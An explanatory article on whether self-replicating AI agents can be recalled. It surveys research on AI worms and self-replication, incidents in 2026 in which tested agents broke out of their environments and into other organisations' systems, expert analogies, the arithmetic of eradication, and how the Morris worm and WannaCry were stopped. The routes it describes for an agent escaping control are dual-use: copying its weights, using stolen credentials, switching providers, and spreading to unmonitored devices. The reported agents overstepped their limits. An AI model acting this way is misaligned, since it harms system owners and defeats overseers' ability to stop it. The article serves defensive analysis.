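# Can a self-replicating AI agent be recalled? Security experts' comparisons and the record of past cases

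## What it means to release, copy and recall an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, chooses and carries out actions to complete a task. It may run commands, send messages or log in to other computers. Some agents can now set up working copies of themselves on other machines without human help, which researchers call self-replication. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) got publicly available models to do this from start to finish on test machines with deliberately planted security holes. There is less evidence of self-replication outside the laboratory. Scripps News reported in *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stressed in October 2026 that it had not yet seen a full rogue replicator.

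An agent counts as released once a working copy runs on a machine that its developer or operator does not control, whether someone put it there on purpose or it got out of a test. Recall means stopping or removing the copies after that point. How hard this is depends first on what a copy contains, because others can withhold anything it needs but does not carry with it.

### What a working copy needs

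A running agent has four parts. The first is the weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Anyone who has this file can run the model. The second is an ordinary program, often called a harness or framework, with text files of instructions and notes. The program turns the model's output into commands and feeds the results back. The third is credentials, the passwords and keys that open accounts, such as one with a company that rents out servers. The fourth is computing power, usually a graphics processor with enough memory to hold the weights.

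Which of these must be copied depends on where the model runs. OpenClaw, an open-source framework that attracted a surge of interest from late January 2026, usually relies on a hosted model. Customers use such a model over the network, while its weights stay on its developer's or a cloud provider's computers. The essay *Personality self-replicators* points out that only about 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another, and that anyone can download the rest for free. In the essay's harmless example, a user called Alice tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, the agent uses her credentials to rent a server, installs the framework there, copies its text files across and starts the new instance, all without moving the model.

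Copying the weights takes much longer than copying text. The same essay puts a model of 500 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) at roughly one terabyte. Sending that over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second would take more than nine days, compared with about a second for a megabyte of text. Smaller models are much faster to copy. Air and colleagues moved a model of 27 billion parameters from machine to machine. At two bytes per parameter, that model is about 54 gigabytes, which would take 12 hours to send over the same connection and far less between data centres.

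Researchers disagree about how much of an agent must be copied to count as self-replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires a complete replica (weights, application code and software environment) set up on other machines without human supervision. Alice's agent would not qualify. Neither would a large model that installs a small one, as happened in an Anthropic experiment that Tom's Hardware describes in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. The large model, GLM-5.2, takes up over a terabyte and stayed on a separate server throughout, while it installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each target. The strict definition is too narrow for recall, since Alice's second agent still has to be found and switched off. But the distinction helps defenders decide where to look. In the Anthropic experiment, switching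 off one server would have removed the model that did the planning.

Copying is only one part of autonomous replication. RepliBench, a set of tests published in April 2025 by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, splits the process into obtaining resources, getting the weights out of the developer's systems, installing them on new computers and persisting there for long periods. An agent that calls a hosted model doesn't need to steal the weights, but it must keep its account open and paid for.

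### Who holds the weights, and who could stop the agent

The cases differ most in who holds the weights. In the table, a worm is a program that spreads between computers by itself. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download.

| Situation | Who holds the weights | Who could stop all copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on a hosted model | The developer or a cloud provider | The provider |
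| Worm that calls a hosted model over the network | The developer or a cloud provider | The provider, unless the worm can switch to another model |
| Open-weight model run by strangers | Everyone who has downloaded it | Nobody; each operator can stop their own copy |
| Weight-carrying replicator | Every infected machine with a copy of the model | Nobody; owners and network operators must act machine by machine |

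An agent that runs on a hosted model is easy to recall. Its user can stop it, the provider can close the account or withdraw the model, and a government can order the provider to do so. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, as the Council on Foreign Relations reported in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Such an order makes sense only when every request to the model passes through its owner's computers.

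A worm that calls a hosted model depends on the same provider, but nobody has signed up for it under their own name. Anthropic's researchers call this type an API-based replicator (an API is the connection through which one program uses another), and in the version that TechRadar relates in *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, the worm steals people's credentials and runs on their accounts. The provider can revoke the stolen keys once it recognises the traffic. *Personality self-replicators* lists other parties who could step in:

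- hosting companies, which can shut down the servers where copies run;
- payment services, which can cut off the money, though cryptocurrency makes this harder;
- anyone who finds a security flaw in the agent framework that disables the agents built on it.

The weak point, as the essay concedes, is that an agent can switch model providers. As open-weight models improve, the agent may not need a provider at all.

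The publisher of an open-weight model cannot switch off copies run by strangers. It can delete its own download page, but not the files on other people's disks. It also cannot rely on the model's safety training, because anyone who holds the weights can change them. Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that GLM-5.3, published by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had a refusal rate on a par with Anthropic's models until Anthropic's testers altered the downloaded weights and reduced the rate to 6%. Anthropic sells a competing product, but the fact that weights can be changed does not depend on its figures. This situation is milder than a worm because each copy still has a human operator, whom a court or a hosting company can reach.

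An AI worm uses a language model to decide how to spread, and a weight-carrying replicator is an AI worm that brings its own model with it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built one inside a closed network, as described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). They stress that it used no commercial service that a vendor could monitor or revoke, and that removing any single machine would not stop it. The defences they name are general ones: detecting the worm, patching the holes it uses, and dividing networks so that one infected machine cannot reach the rest.

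Some infected machines matter more than others, even when a worm has "no single point of control". In the design by Guan and colleagues, infected devices too weak to run a model send their queries to infected machines with graphics processors. Cleaning those stronger machines first should leave the weak ones without a model, at least until they find another. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes a variant that downloads its weights afresh from a public hub at each new machine, so its growth depends on the hub. Sending weights is also conspicuous, and TechRadar mentions transfers of several gigabytes to newly infected devices as a sign that defenders could watch for.

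Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI system can replicate on its own. This fairly describes an agent that carries its own model weights and has already spread widely, but it is too strong for a worm that relies on a hosted model, because cutting off access to one provider may stop every copy.

### Five ways of stopping a system

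People who write about rogue agents often use "shut down" for several different things. Five terms keep them apart.

- Containment keeps a system from leaving the place where it runs, or limits how far it spreads. It failed when Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained access to the systems of three organisations, as Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026.
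- A kill switch is a means, in place beforehand, of stopping a system on command. A provider's ability to withdraw a hosted model from every customer is one.
- A takedown is action by police, courts or companies against the servers, domains or accounts that a system depends on. In 2021 agencies from eight countries seized the servers of the malware Emotet and made arrests.
- Recall stops or removes copies after release. If Alice deletes the server that her agent rented overnight, she has recalled the second copy.
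- Eradication is complete recall: no working copy is left and none can return. Alice would also have to make sure that there was never a third copy, and that nobody could start a new one from saved files.

A takedown can succeed without eradicating the malware. *Personality self-replicators* notes that Emotet was spreading again within a year of its takedown. Similarly, a kill switch can stop every copy from working but leave the files in place.

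### The arithmetic of removal

If each copy makes new copies at a rate of *b* per day and defenders remove copies at a rate of *d* per copy per day, then N₀ copies become N₀ × e^((b − d)t) after *t* days. The number falls only if defenders remove copies faster than the copies multiply (*d* > *b*).

Both rates are per copy, so the number of copies matters when a response team has a fixed capacity. A team that can clean 500 machines a day will eventually remove 400 copies that double daily, but not 4,000.

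Nobody knows what *b* would be for a real outbreak. Zhou and Freeman expect a small replicator that carries its own model weights and runs on household devices to take days to double in number. In one run by Air and colleagues, an agent passed through three machines in succession in 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per machine. This was a speed under favourable conditions rather than a forecast, since every target had a planted flaw and no further defences. In the group's separate trials, the same model completed a single copy in only a third of its attempts, excluding refusals.

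Eradication asks for more than a falling number, because the last copy counts as much as the first. If defenders find each of N copies independently with probability *p*, their chance of catching all of them is p^N. Take 1,000 copies and a search that finds 99% of them:

- On average 10 copies survive (1,000 × 0.01).
- The chance that none survives is 0.99^1000, or about 4 in 100,000.
- If the 10 survivors double every day, there are 1,000 again in under seven days, because it takes 6.6 doublings to grow a hundredfold.

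At one doubling every three days the recovery takes about 20 days, and at one every 54 minutes about six hours.

Starting a search early helps much more than making it more thorough. For an even chance of catching all 1,000 copies, defenders can miss only about 7 in 10,000, and for a 95% chance, only about 1 in 20,000. The same search that catches each copy 99% of the time would catch all the copies nine times out of ten if there were 10, and a little more than one time in three if there were 100.

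Repeating the search also works, but only if the searches are frequent enough. Suppose the copies double daily and each search removes 99% of them. With weekly searches, 10 survivors become 1,280 by the next search, which leaves about 13, so the population grows over time. With a search every six days, the 10 become 640, the next search leaves about 6, and the population shrinks.

All of this assumes constant growth, which no real outbreak keeps up because vulnerable machines run out. On the closed network of 33 machines that Guan and colleagues used, a worm that starts on one machine can double only about five times before reaching them all. Chance also matters when few copies survive, since an owner may wipe or replace a machine that holds one. In the standard model of random births and deaths, if *b* is greater than *d*, the chance that *n* survivors and all their descendants eventually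 die out is (d/b)^n. If copies disappear at half the rate at which they multiply, that chance is one in two for a single survivor and about one in a thousand for ten.

The assumption of independence matters more. If all 1,000 copies call the same hosted model, and the provider has a 99% chance of recognising and blocking them as a group, the average number of survivors is still 10. But there is now a 99% chance that no copy survives and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do, whereas the independent search almost always left a few. A shared point of failure makes a nearly hopeless eradication likely to succeed, provided that every copy depends on it. If 20 of the copies can switch to another provider, the block leaves those 20 running, and the calculation starts again with them.

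Dependence can also help the worm survive. A second search straight after the first would leave 0.1 copies on average if the missed copies were as easy to find as the rest, but it may leave more because copies often escape for a shared reason, such as running on equipment that nobody maintains. Some of that equipment cannot be patched. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that the way to patch a home router is to throw it away and buy a new one. Until the owner replaces it, a cleaned router keeps the flaw that let the worm in, and any surviving copy that can reach it may reinfect it.

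## What experts compare released AI agents to

Security specialists mostly compare a self-copying AI agent to known malware, especially worms and botnets, which are sets of hijacked machines that act together. AI researchers, journalists and columnists have also compared such agents to invasive species, cars with bad brakes and the spirits of folk tales. Each comparison suggests who, if anyone, could stop the copies. For example, a carmaker can recall its cars, but nobody in the myth of Pandora's box could return what had escaped.

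Most of these comparisons date from June to October 2026. In June, a team in Toronto published its AI worm. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In October, Anthropic reported its experiments with household devices.

### Worms

Nicolas Papernot led the team behind the worm that Guan and colleagues describe. He holds posts in computer engineering and computer science and a research chair in AI, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*. In an October 2026 interview with the news agency AFP, published in The Standard as *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop*, he explained why older worms were easier to stop. They exploited a fixed set of flaws, so fixing those flaws kept them off every updated machine. An AI worm can look for a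 different way into each device, including ways that are not software bugs, such as a password that somebody uses for several services.

Two other specialists draw the same contrast between AI worms and earlier ones. David Lie, a Toronto professor who took no direct part in the study, said in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* that earlier worms could only follow their designer's instructions, while this one "can learn". Wang Liejun, who works on security at the Chinese company Qi'anxin, compared AI worms with the 2017 worm WannaCry in an October 2026 interview for *AI蠕虫带来网络安全新挑战，或能自主部署、复制并在智能设备间传播* (张, 2026). He said WannaCry's fatal weakness was that it used a single known flaw, so a patch largely contained it, whereas an AI worm can judge its own next step and pass on what worked to the next copy.

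If they are right, no single patch will stop an AI worm, but patching can still help. According to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026), the Toronto prototype targeted publicly known flaws and common configuration mistakes, and did not need to discover new ones. Fixes therefore exist for most of the weaknesses it used, but defenders must apply many of them, on machines whose owners are often slow to update.

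The comparison with older worms also overlooks the AI model that an agent needs to run. WannaCry didn't depend on an AI company, but a worm that calls a hosted model does, and the provider can cut off its access. Guan and colleagues call central safety controls "structurally irrelevant" to their worm, but this is true only because the worm carries its own model.

Papernot also argues that a worm would make it worthwhile to infect even a coffee shop's computer or a laptop that sits unused in a basement, as a base for further attacks. Attackers used to pick valuable targets because time and computing power were limited, but "once a worm is launched, the cost would drop to nearly zero", he said in Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet*, because the worm runs on other people's hardware. More copies would therefore sit on neglected machines, where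 searches tend to miss them.

Several people who accept the word "worm" are much less worried about the threat. Trevor Horwitz, chief information security officer at the security company TrustNet, said in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* that AI worms are not a new category of risk. He expects real company networks to slow a worm down because they are "messy", with old systems, inconsistent settings and security tools that a laboratory lacks. Wang thinks the long-term warning is justified, but he told 张 that AI worms can spread only to a very limited extent now and do not yet call for a serious response. Lie pointed out that AI can also help find and repair the flaws that worms exploit.

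### Botnets and a slime mould

Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech, has studied internet worms since the early 2000s and co-wrote a 2017 study of Mirai, a botnet built from routers and cameras. He doubts that "worm" is the right word for what Anthropic tested in October 2026. In one experiment, a single model was split across many devices because none had enough memory to hold all of it. "It's not like a worm or a virus," Bailey said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, since no complete copy moves to each machine. He expects a real attack to work more like a dropper, a small program that gets onto a device and then installs other code. Most infected devices would hold only a coordination tool that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network.

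Recall looks more feasible in Bailey's version. If thousands of devices depend on instructions, defenders can look for the source, and the devices would stay idle without it. But the source might be hard to find, because the model giving the instructions could run on hijacked machines and move between them. Police may also be able to arrest the operator of an ordinary botnet, whereas an AI botnet might keep running after its operator had gone. Bailey's objection doesn't apply to every AI worm. The Toronto prototype ran its whole model on each infected machine that was powerful enough, which is much closer to what he means by copying.

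He expects self-replicating models to appear ("I think they're real") but thinks they will mainly take over work that malware developers now do themselves. Mirai's developers, for example, had to adapt their program by hand to each new type of chip, and an AI model could do that for them. He thinks the defence is still what security staff have recommended for decades: patches, isolated networks and good passwords.

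Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, also used the comparison in a September 2026 essay, warning that a botnet of AI agents could cause billions of dollars in damage. The Associated Press discussed the essay in a 23 September report, which SecurityWeek published as *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) and Gulf News published as *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*.

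Anthropic compared a model running on household devices to a "digital slime mold" in a blog post of October 2026. *AI Could Soon Feed On Smart Devices Like a 'Digital Slime Mold'* (Wright, 2026) took the phrase from that post. A slime mould has no brain or other central organ, and a piece cut from it can grow into a new one. The comparison therefore suggests that clearing some of the devices would achieve little, but it fits poorly when the model is divided among them. If 15 television boxes share a model because none can hold it alone, no box can run the model without the others. Disconnecting one may therefore stop all 15, unless another device holds the same part of the model.

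### Invasive species and tame animals

The journalist Billy Perrigo compared escaped AI to an invasive species in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (TIME, 1 September 2026). Perrigo took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that an AI escape could happen soon. An invasive species is one that people bring to a new place, where it establishes itself and does harm. It doesn't depend on a supplier that could cut it off, so removing it means finding the animals or plants themselves. The comparison fits an agent that carries its own weights quite closely, but not one that calls a hosted model. Unlike animals, though, independent copies of an agent all run the same program, so a flaw that disables one may disable all the others.

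Researchers have also taken the biology more literally. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, summarised in TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, warns that when AI systems vary, reproduce and compete, any imperfect control on their reproduction will favour the ones that escape it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. For example, if 10 of 1,000 copies differ in a way that defenders' searches miss, a search that removes the other 990 leaves only copies it can't find. If those copies pass the difference on, repeating the search won't find their descendants either.

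Evolution requires differences that copies inherit, and current designs offer few because a copied weights file is identical to the original. Bailey notes that an AI botnet would have to retrain its own models to change its behaviour as some older worms do. Anthropic did not attempt such retraining, but its copies did leave notes for their successors, which got better at setting themselves up. Notes are a form of inheritance, though much weaker than new weights.

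Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, assumes that some agents will stay out of anyone's control. He describes self-governing agents as "something like a new species" in Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, an interview given after the incidents of summer 2026. He teaches the subject with the centre's director, Jonathan Zittrain, and its senior adviser, Jordi Weinstock, using the domestication of animals as an analogy. Joseph would consider giving agents a limited legal personhood, like that of companies, with rights in exchange for obligations.

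His doubts about recall are more specific than the analogy. Shutting down a harmful agent, he says, takes three things:

- tracing the harm to an AI agent in the first place;
- finding the hardware it runs on and the person responsible for it;
- having some means of forcing that hardware to shut down.

All three conditions must be met to stop each copy. If each independently had a 90% chance of being met, defenders would stop a given copy only 73% of the time. Joseph lists places where the second or third condition would fail, among them foreign data centres, botnets and anonymous servers paid for in cryptocurrency.

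He also names two weaknesses of the analogy. People have moral feelings about animals that they may not want to extend to software, and they picture an animal doing harm in a single violent act, while agents may do harm only in large numbers and over time. A third weakness is that people domesticated animals by choosing which ones would breed, but they would not have that control over a self-copying agent.

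Two looser animal comparisons come from the press. In September 2026, The Nation's column *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* likened the summer's incidents to cockroaches, because seeing one usually means there are more. This comparison is about detection, and it rightly suggests that the number of known copies is only a minimum. In the same column, Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, fears that future swarms "could cover their tracks better". On 17 September, TMZ's *A.I. Expert Jeffrey Ladish Compares Rogue Bots to 'Jurassic Park' Raptors* (2026) presented agents as increasingly hard to contain, like the film's velociraptors. Ladish, who heads an AI safety group, has made a much stronger claim about recall.

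### Could anyone switch it off?

Ladish's group, Palisade Research, ran the copying tests that Air and colleagues reported. When the group published them, Ladish told The Guardian that the world was fast approaching a point where "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI", according to Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He reasoned that such a system could take its own weights out of its developer's computers and copy itself to thousands of others around the world.

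Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technology, described a similar escape to the Associated Press. He said an agent could rent or take over computing power elsewhere, and its original developer could then no longer turn it off. The new host might not know it was there.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security (testing systems by attacking them), thinks Palisade's tests are weak evidence of what would happen on real networks. He compared the test environments to "soft jelly" because the researchers had planted the flaws for the models to find. He accepts that the result was probably a first, but notes that malware has copied itself between machines for decades. He also doubts such an agent could spread unnoticed, because sending 100 gigabytes to each newly hacked machine would be very conspicuous on a company network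 with even moderate monitoring.

O'Reilly's objection makes a fast, unnoticed spread through well-run companies unlikely. At one gigabit per second, 100 gigabytes take more than 13 minutes to arrive, and a transfer of that size is easy to spot on a monitored network. The objection is weaker against a slow spread through neglected equipment. Home networks are often unmonitored, smaller models require smaller transfers that are harder to notice, and the weaker devices in the Toronto design needed no weights.

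John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell who studies how to control the behaviour of AI models, also objects mainly because of the models' size. He agrees that the situation could get out of control if a model kept "popping up" in countries beyond the reach of whoever was shutting it down. He calls this "completely unrealistic" for now, because the most capable models need massive data centres and few places could host them. This is a good reason to doubt that the strongest models will spread from laptop to laptop, but it doesn't apply to the smaller models that had already copied themselves in tests before he spoke. Ladish's claim is therefore more plausible for a weak agent than for a strong one, although none of the tests had shown thousands of copies in the wild.

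### A car with defective brakes

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, wants the government to treat agents as faulty products. On 26 September, he complained in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026) that the US government had ordered "no product recall". Two weeks later, after news of further incidents at Anthropic, he wrote in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (2026) that such agents should be taken off the market "just like a car with defective brakes" until their makers can fix them.

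The comparison to car recalls assumes that a known company made the product and still has some control over it. That is true of agents on hosted models. The temporary recall that Marcus wants would be even easier for them than for cars, since no customer has to drive to a garage. The comparison fails for agents on open-weight models, because the publisher has no control over downloaded copies. It also doesn't account for agents that copy themselves, which cars can't do.

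Marcus also uses "recall" in a narrower sense than stopping every copy, since he is asking for agents to be taken off the market. Withdrawing a product from customers would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were taking part in OpenAI's own security test. To stop agents like these, a recall order would also have to cover a company's internal use of its models.

### Genies, brooms and Pandora's box

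In August 2026, security expert Bruce Schneier told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that AI agents are like the genie of folklore, who grants a wish exactly as worded, to the wisher's regret. His example was an Australian man whose agent reportedly got him into a full Pilates class by hacking the gym's booking system and cancelling another customer's place. The comparison explains how an agent might do harm while following instructions, but it is not about whether anyone could later find and stop the agent's copies.

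The same month, a South African columnist combined the genie with two other stories in the Sunday Times' *The AI Pandora's Box is open* (2026). One was Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. He chops it to pieces, but every splinter becomes another broom with buckets, so attacking them one by one fails. The sorcerer then comes home and ends the flood at once, because he commands the spell that moves all the brooms.

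The columnist also compares the agents of OpenAI and Anthropic to Pandora's box, whose troubles nobody can put back once they are out. This comparison implies that the agents can't be recalled, while the story of the sorcerer implies that they can. The sorcerer story fits these agents better because their models ran under their developers' control, whereas Pandora's box fits models whose weights have been published.

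### Negligence, and the word "rogue"

Some experts reject the picture of an AI that breaks free. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne, told the Associated Press that the Hugging Face attack was a case of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. He sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, though he was hardly defending the company. Vishal Misra, a professor and vice dean of computing and AI at Columbia University, said that "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the test environments had been extremely lax. He said the agents communicated with each other because their training had rewarded them for it.

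Few people firmly defend the word "rogue", even among those who use it. In PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, William Brangham conceded that it was not necessarily an appropriate term, then used it again because he lacked a better one. Thickstun told Anadolu that unexpected behaviour is not in itself evidence of "rogue AI", and that AI companies have an interest in exaggerating what their systems can do. Schneier disagreed with him about the publicity and noted that similar behaviour had since appeared in other evaluations, including those of the UK AI Security Institute.

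The word "rogue" causes some confusion because it can describe either an agent that acts against its instructions or one that nobody controls any longer. Misra's objection to the first meaning is strong, because an agent that breaks into a server to finish its assigned task has not acquired an agenda of its own. But recall depends on whether anyone still controls the agent, and a worm is no easier to remove if it obeys its author perfectly. Papernot stresses that a human launches the worm, but adds that it can then replicate by itself.

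The word can also hide who was responsible. If an agent escaped because a company built a poor test environment, the company can prevent the next escape by building a better one. Marcus shares that diagnosis, telling PBS that security firms regarded OpenAI's precautions as "amateur hour", but he still wants the agents recalled. Guerrero-Saade and Misra make a good case for better containment, but their explanation of this attack doesn't cover what defenders could do about copies that had already reached other people's machines.

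### One stopping point or many

The comparisons give different answers to a question that defenders can test: is there one point at which somebody can stop all the copies?

| Comparison | One stopping point? | AI agent it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Yes: the flaw it uses | One with a single fixed way of spreading |
| AI worm, as Papernot describes it | No | One that carries its own model and varies its attacks |
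| Botnet | Sometimes: whatever issues the instructions | Many weak devices that depend on a few strong ones |
| Invasive or new species | No | One that needs no supplier and has no known owner |
| Defective car | Yes: the maker | One that runs on a hosted model |
| Sorcerer's apprentice | Yes: the sorcerer | One whose developer still controls the model |
| Pandora's box | No | One built on published weights |

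Defenders can test whether an agent has a single stopping point by naming the suspected one in advance, such as a flaw, a server, an account or a company, then removing it and counting the copies still running a week or a month later. If none are running and none come back, the agent had a single stopping point. If some are still running, defenders need to find out what those copies were using instead.

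## How the Morris worm and WannaCry were stopped

The Morris worm of November 1988 and WannaCry in May 2017 each spread to thousands of computers within hours, and defenders ended the worst of both outbreaks within about two days. Administrators cleaned and repaired the machines infected by the Morris worm, which died out in about a month. A researcher found a way to switch WannaCry off, but this left the machines as vulnerable as before, and altered copies of the worm were still spreading more than two years later.

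### Why the Morris worm spread too fast

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, wanted to show how weak network security was, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit judgment that upheld his conviction. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers. His worm could infect two makes of computer running versions of the Unix operating system. It could get in through a flaw in a mail program, a flaw in a program for looking up other users, guessed passwords, or logins that one machine accepted from another without a password.

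Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without drawing attention. Each copy was therefore supposed to check whether a machine was already infected and, if so, leave it alone. But he worried that administrators would fake a "yes" to protect their machines, so he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the check would run. On the first night, one computer at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell, according to Spafford's *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991). If all of them had reached the check, the one-in-seven rule would have added about 32 copies to that machine.

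Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who analysed the program, describes the rule differently, saying that one copy in seven never looked for others. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, also found that copies that started within seconds of each other often failed to notice one another, and that a copy due to quit worked through much of its list of attacks before doing so. Copies on the same machine tended to attack different targets, so an overloaded machine also spread the worm faster.

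These mistakes helped the defenders. The workload on one infected machine at the University of Utah rose to ten times the usual maximum within about an hour. Eichin and Rochlis consider the faulty check critical to the worm's failure, because the slowdown made people notice the worm and fight back.

### Two days of disconnecting and patching

Spafford pieced together the response mainly from emails. All times are US Eastern.

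| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, about 5 pm | The worm starts |
| 9 pm | Stanford University discovers it |
| Thursday, 3:34 am | A friend of Morris posts an anonymous warning |
| 5:54 am | Berkeley sends out a first patch, for the mail program |
| 11:30 am | The US military cuts the mail links between its network and the research network |
| 2:50 pm | Purdue warns that the worm has reinfected patched machines |
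| 9:20 pm | Purdue confirms a simple change that blocks the worm |
| Friday, 5:20 pm | Berkeley posts its final patches |
| Tuesday | Most machines are back on the network |
| Early December | Last recorded infection attempt |

The first patch failed at Purdue because it closed only one of the worm's ways in. Edward Wang at Berkeley had worked out the flaw in the lookup program by about 8 am on Thursday, but his colleagues didn't read his message for more than 12 hours. Two people at Purdue found the same flaw that evening, but a mail error kept their explanation from leaving the university. Berkeley then sent out a patch for the flaw, which arrived corrupted. The defenders understood the worm quite quickly but lost much of the time to communication failures.

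Eichin and Rochlis found that full isolation from the network was very effective at keeping the Morris worm out, but they call the decision of many sites to shut off email a "serious mistake". The worm had other ways in, and those sites could no longer receive instructions for removing it.

Cleaning a single machine was easy. But an administrator from the research company Bellcore recalled ten years later on the security mailing list Bugtraq that the worm came straight back unless you cut off a whole section of the network and cleaned every machine in it before reconnecting. At the statistics centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), machines kept reinfecting each other. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, cleaning machines raised the rate of removal (*d*) but did not lower the rate of copying (*b*), which patches and isolation did.

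By Friday evening the worm was gone from most sites, according to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors. The remaining copies did not last long. The worm deleted its files from the disk and ran only in memory, so switching a computer off removed it. The court noted that computers were typically switched off every week or two. This helps explain how the worm died out even though users told the GAO that several manufacturers had still not supplied patches more than a month after the attack.

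### Where the figure of 6,000 machines came from

The figure of 6,000 computers infected by the Morris worm, given in many accounts, is based on a guess rather than a count. On the Thursday evening, MIT staff told a television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had hit perhaps 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. *With Microscope and Tweezers* calls the 10% "a pure guess". Journalists applied it to the whole internet, and some reported the result as a minimum.

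The GAO found no official estimate, partly because no organisation was responsible for making one, and noted that other sites did not necessarily have the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who surveyed users over the internet estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 machines were infected. Spafford's figure of less than 5% of machines would also mean fewer than 3,000, which makes this lower range more believable. However, the survey was not a full count, because it included only people who chose to answer. Defenders can therefore know that a worm is gone without knowing how many copies there were.

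### The warning that arrived too late

Morris soon saw that the worm was out of control, but he had no way to stop it. Spafford found nothing in the program that could halt its spread. Morris phoned a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who posted an anonymous message with three steps for keeping the worm out. The message covered the flaw in the lookup program about 16 hours before anyone else's description of it reached Spafford's mailing list.

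Hardly anyone received the message in time. Eichin and Rochlis write that it waited 20 hours at a relay, a computer that passed mail between networks, but the time stamps they reprint show nearly 47 hours. That matches the "almost two days" in *A Tour of the Worm*, an account by Donn Seeley of the University of Utah. The message reached MIT at about 6 am on Saturday, more than 12 hours after Berkeley had posted its final patches.

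The court blamed a clogged network for the delay, but Seeley writes that the relay's operators had shut it down to fight the worm. His explanation is more convincing, since Eichin and Rochlis also say that the relay was offline for most of the crisis. Even a worm's author who wants to help may therefore be unable to if he can reach people only through the network under attack.

Spafford's colleagues at a review meeting the following week credited the quick recovery almost entirely to an informal network of Unix experts. Within weeks, the US defence research agency DARPA funded a permanent emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University.

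### The web address that halted WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands money to restore them. It spread by itself through a flaw in Windows file sharing. Microsoft had already released a patch, but millions of computers did not have it, as Dark Reading's *WannaCry Detections At An All-Time High* notes. On Friday 12 May 2017 the worm hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017).

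Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, described the day of the WannaCry attack in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). The attack began at about 9 am British time, and by 2:30 pm hospitals across the country were reporting infections. Hutchins ran a copy of the worm on a test machine, saw it contact a web address that nobody owned, and registered the address. The registration cost him $10.69, according to the news agency UNIAN.

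Hutchins did not yet know that registering the address had stopped the worm. Before doing any damage, WannaCry tried to connect to the address. If the connection failed, the worm encrypted the computer's files and went on spreading. If it succeeded, the program closed. At around 6:30 pm an employee mistakenly told Hutchins that registering the address had set off the encryption. He checked by running the worm twice more. With the address reachable nothing happened, and with it blocked the worm encrypted his test files. He had registered the address between five and a half and nine and a half hours after the attack began.

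The purpose of the check is uncertain. Hutchins believes it was a clumsy attempt to keep researchers from studying the worm. Some test environments answer requests for any web address, even one that doesn't exist, so a reply would have suggested that a researcher was running the program. By registering the address, he made every infected computer look like a test environment. Dark Reading reports that the security company Sophos has suggested another explanation, that the attackers wanted a way to stop the worm. Hutchins's explanation seems more likely, because an address that anyone could buy would be a strange choice for an off switch.

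In *WannaCry Aftershock*, a report for Sophos, Mackenzie calls the discovery a lucky break, but it was only partly luck. Hutchins had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year as part of his job, so that infected machines would connect to his server, known as a sinkhole, where he could count them and have their owners notified. He was lucky that this address also stopped the worm.

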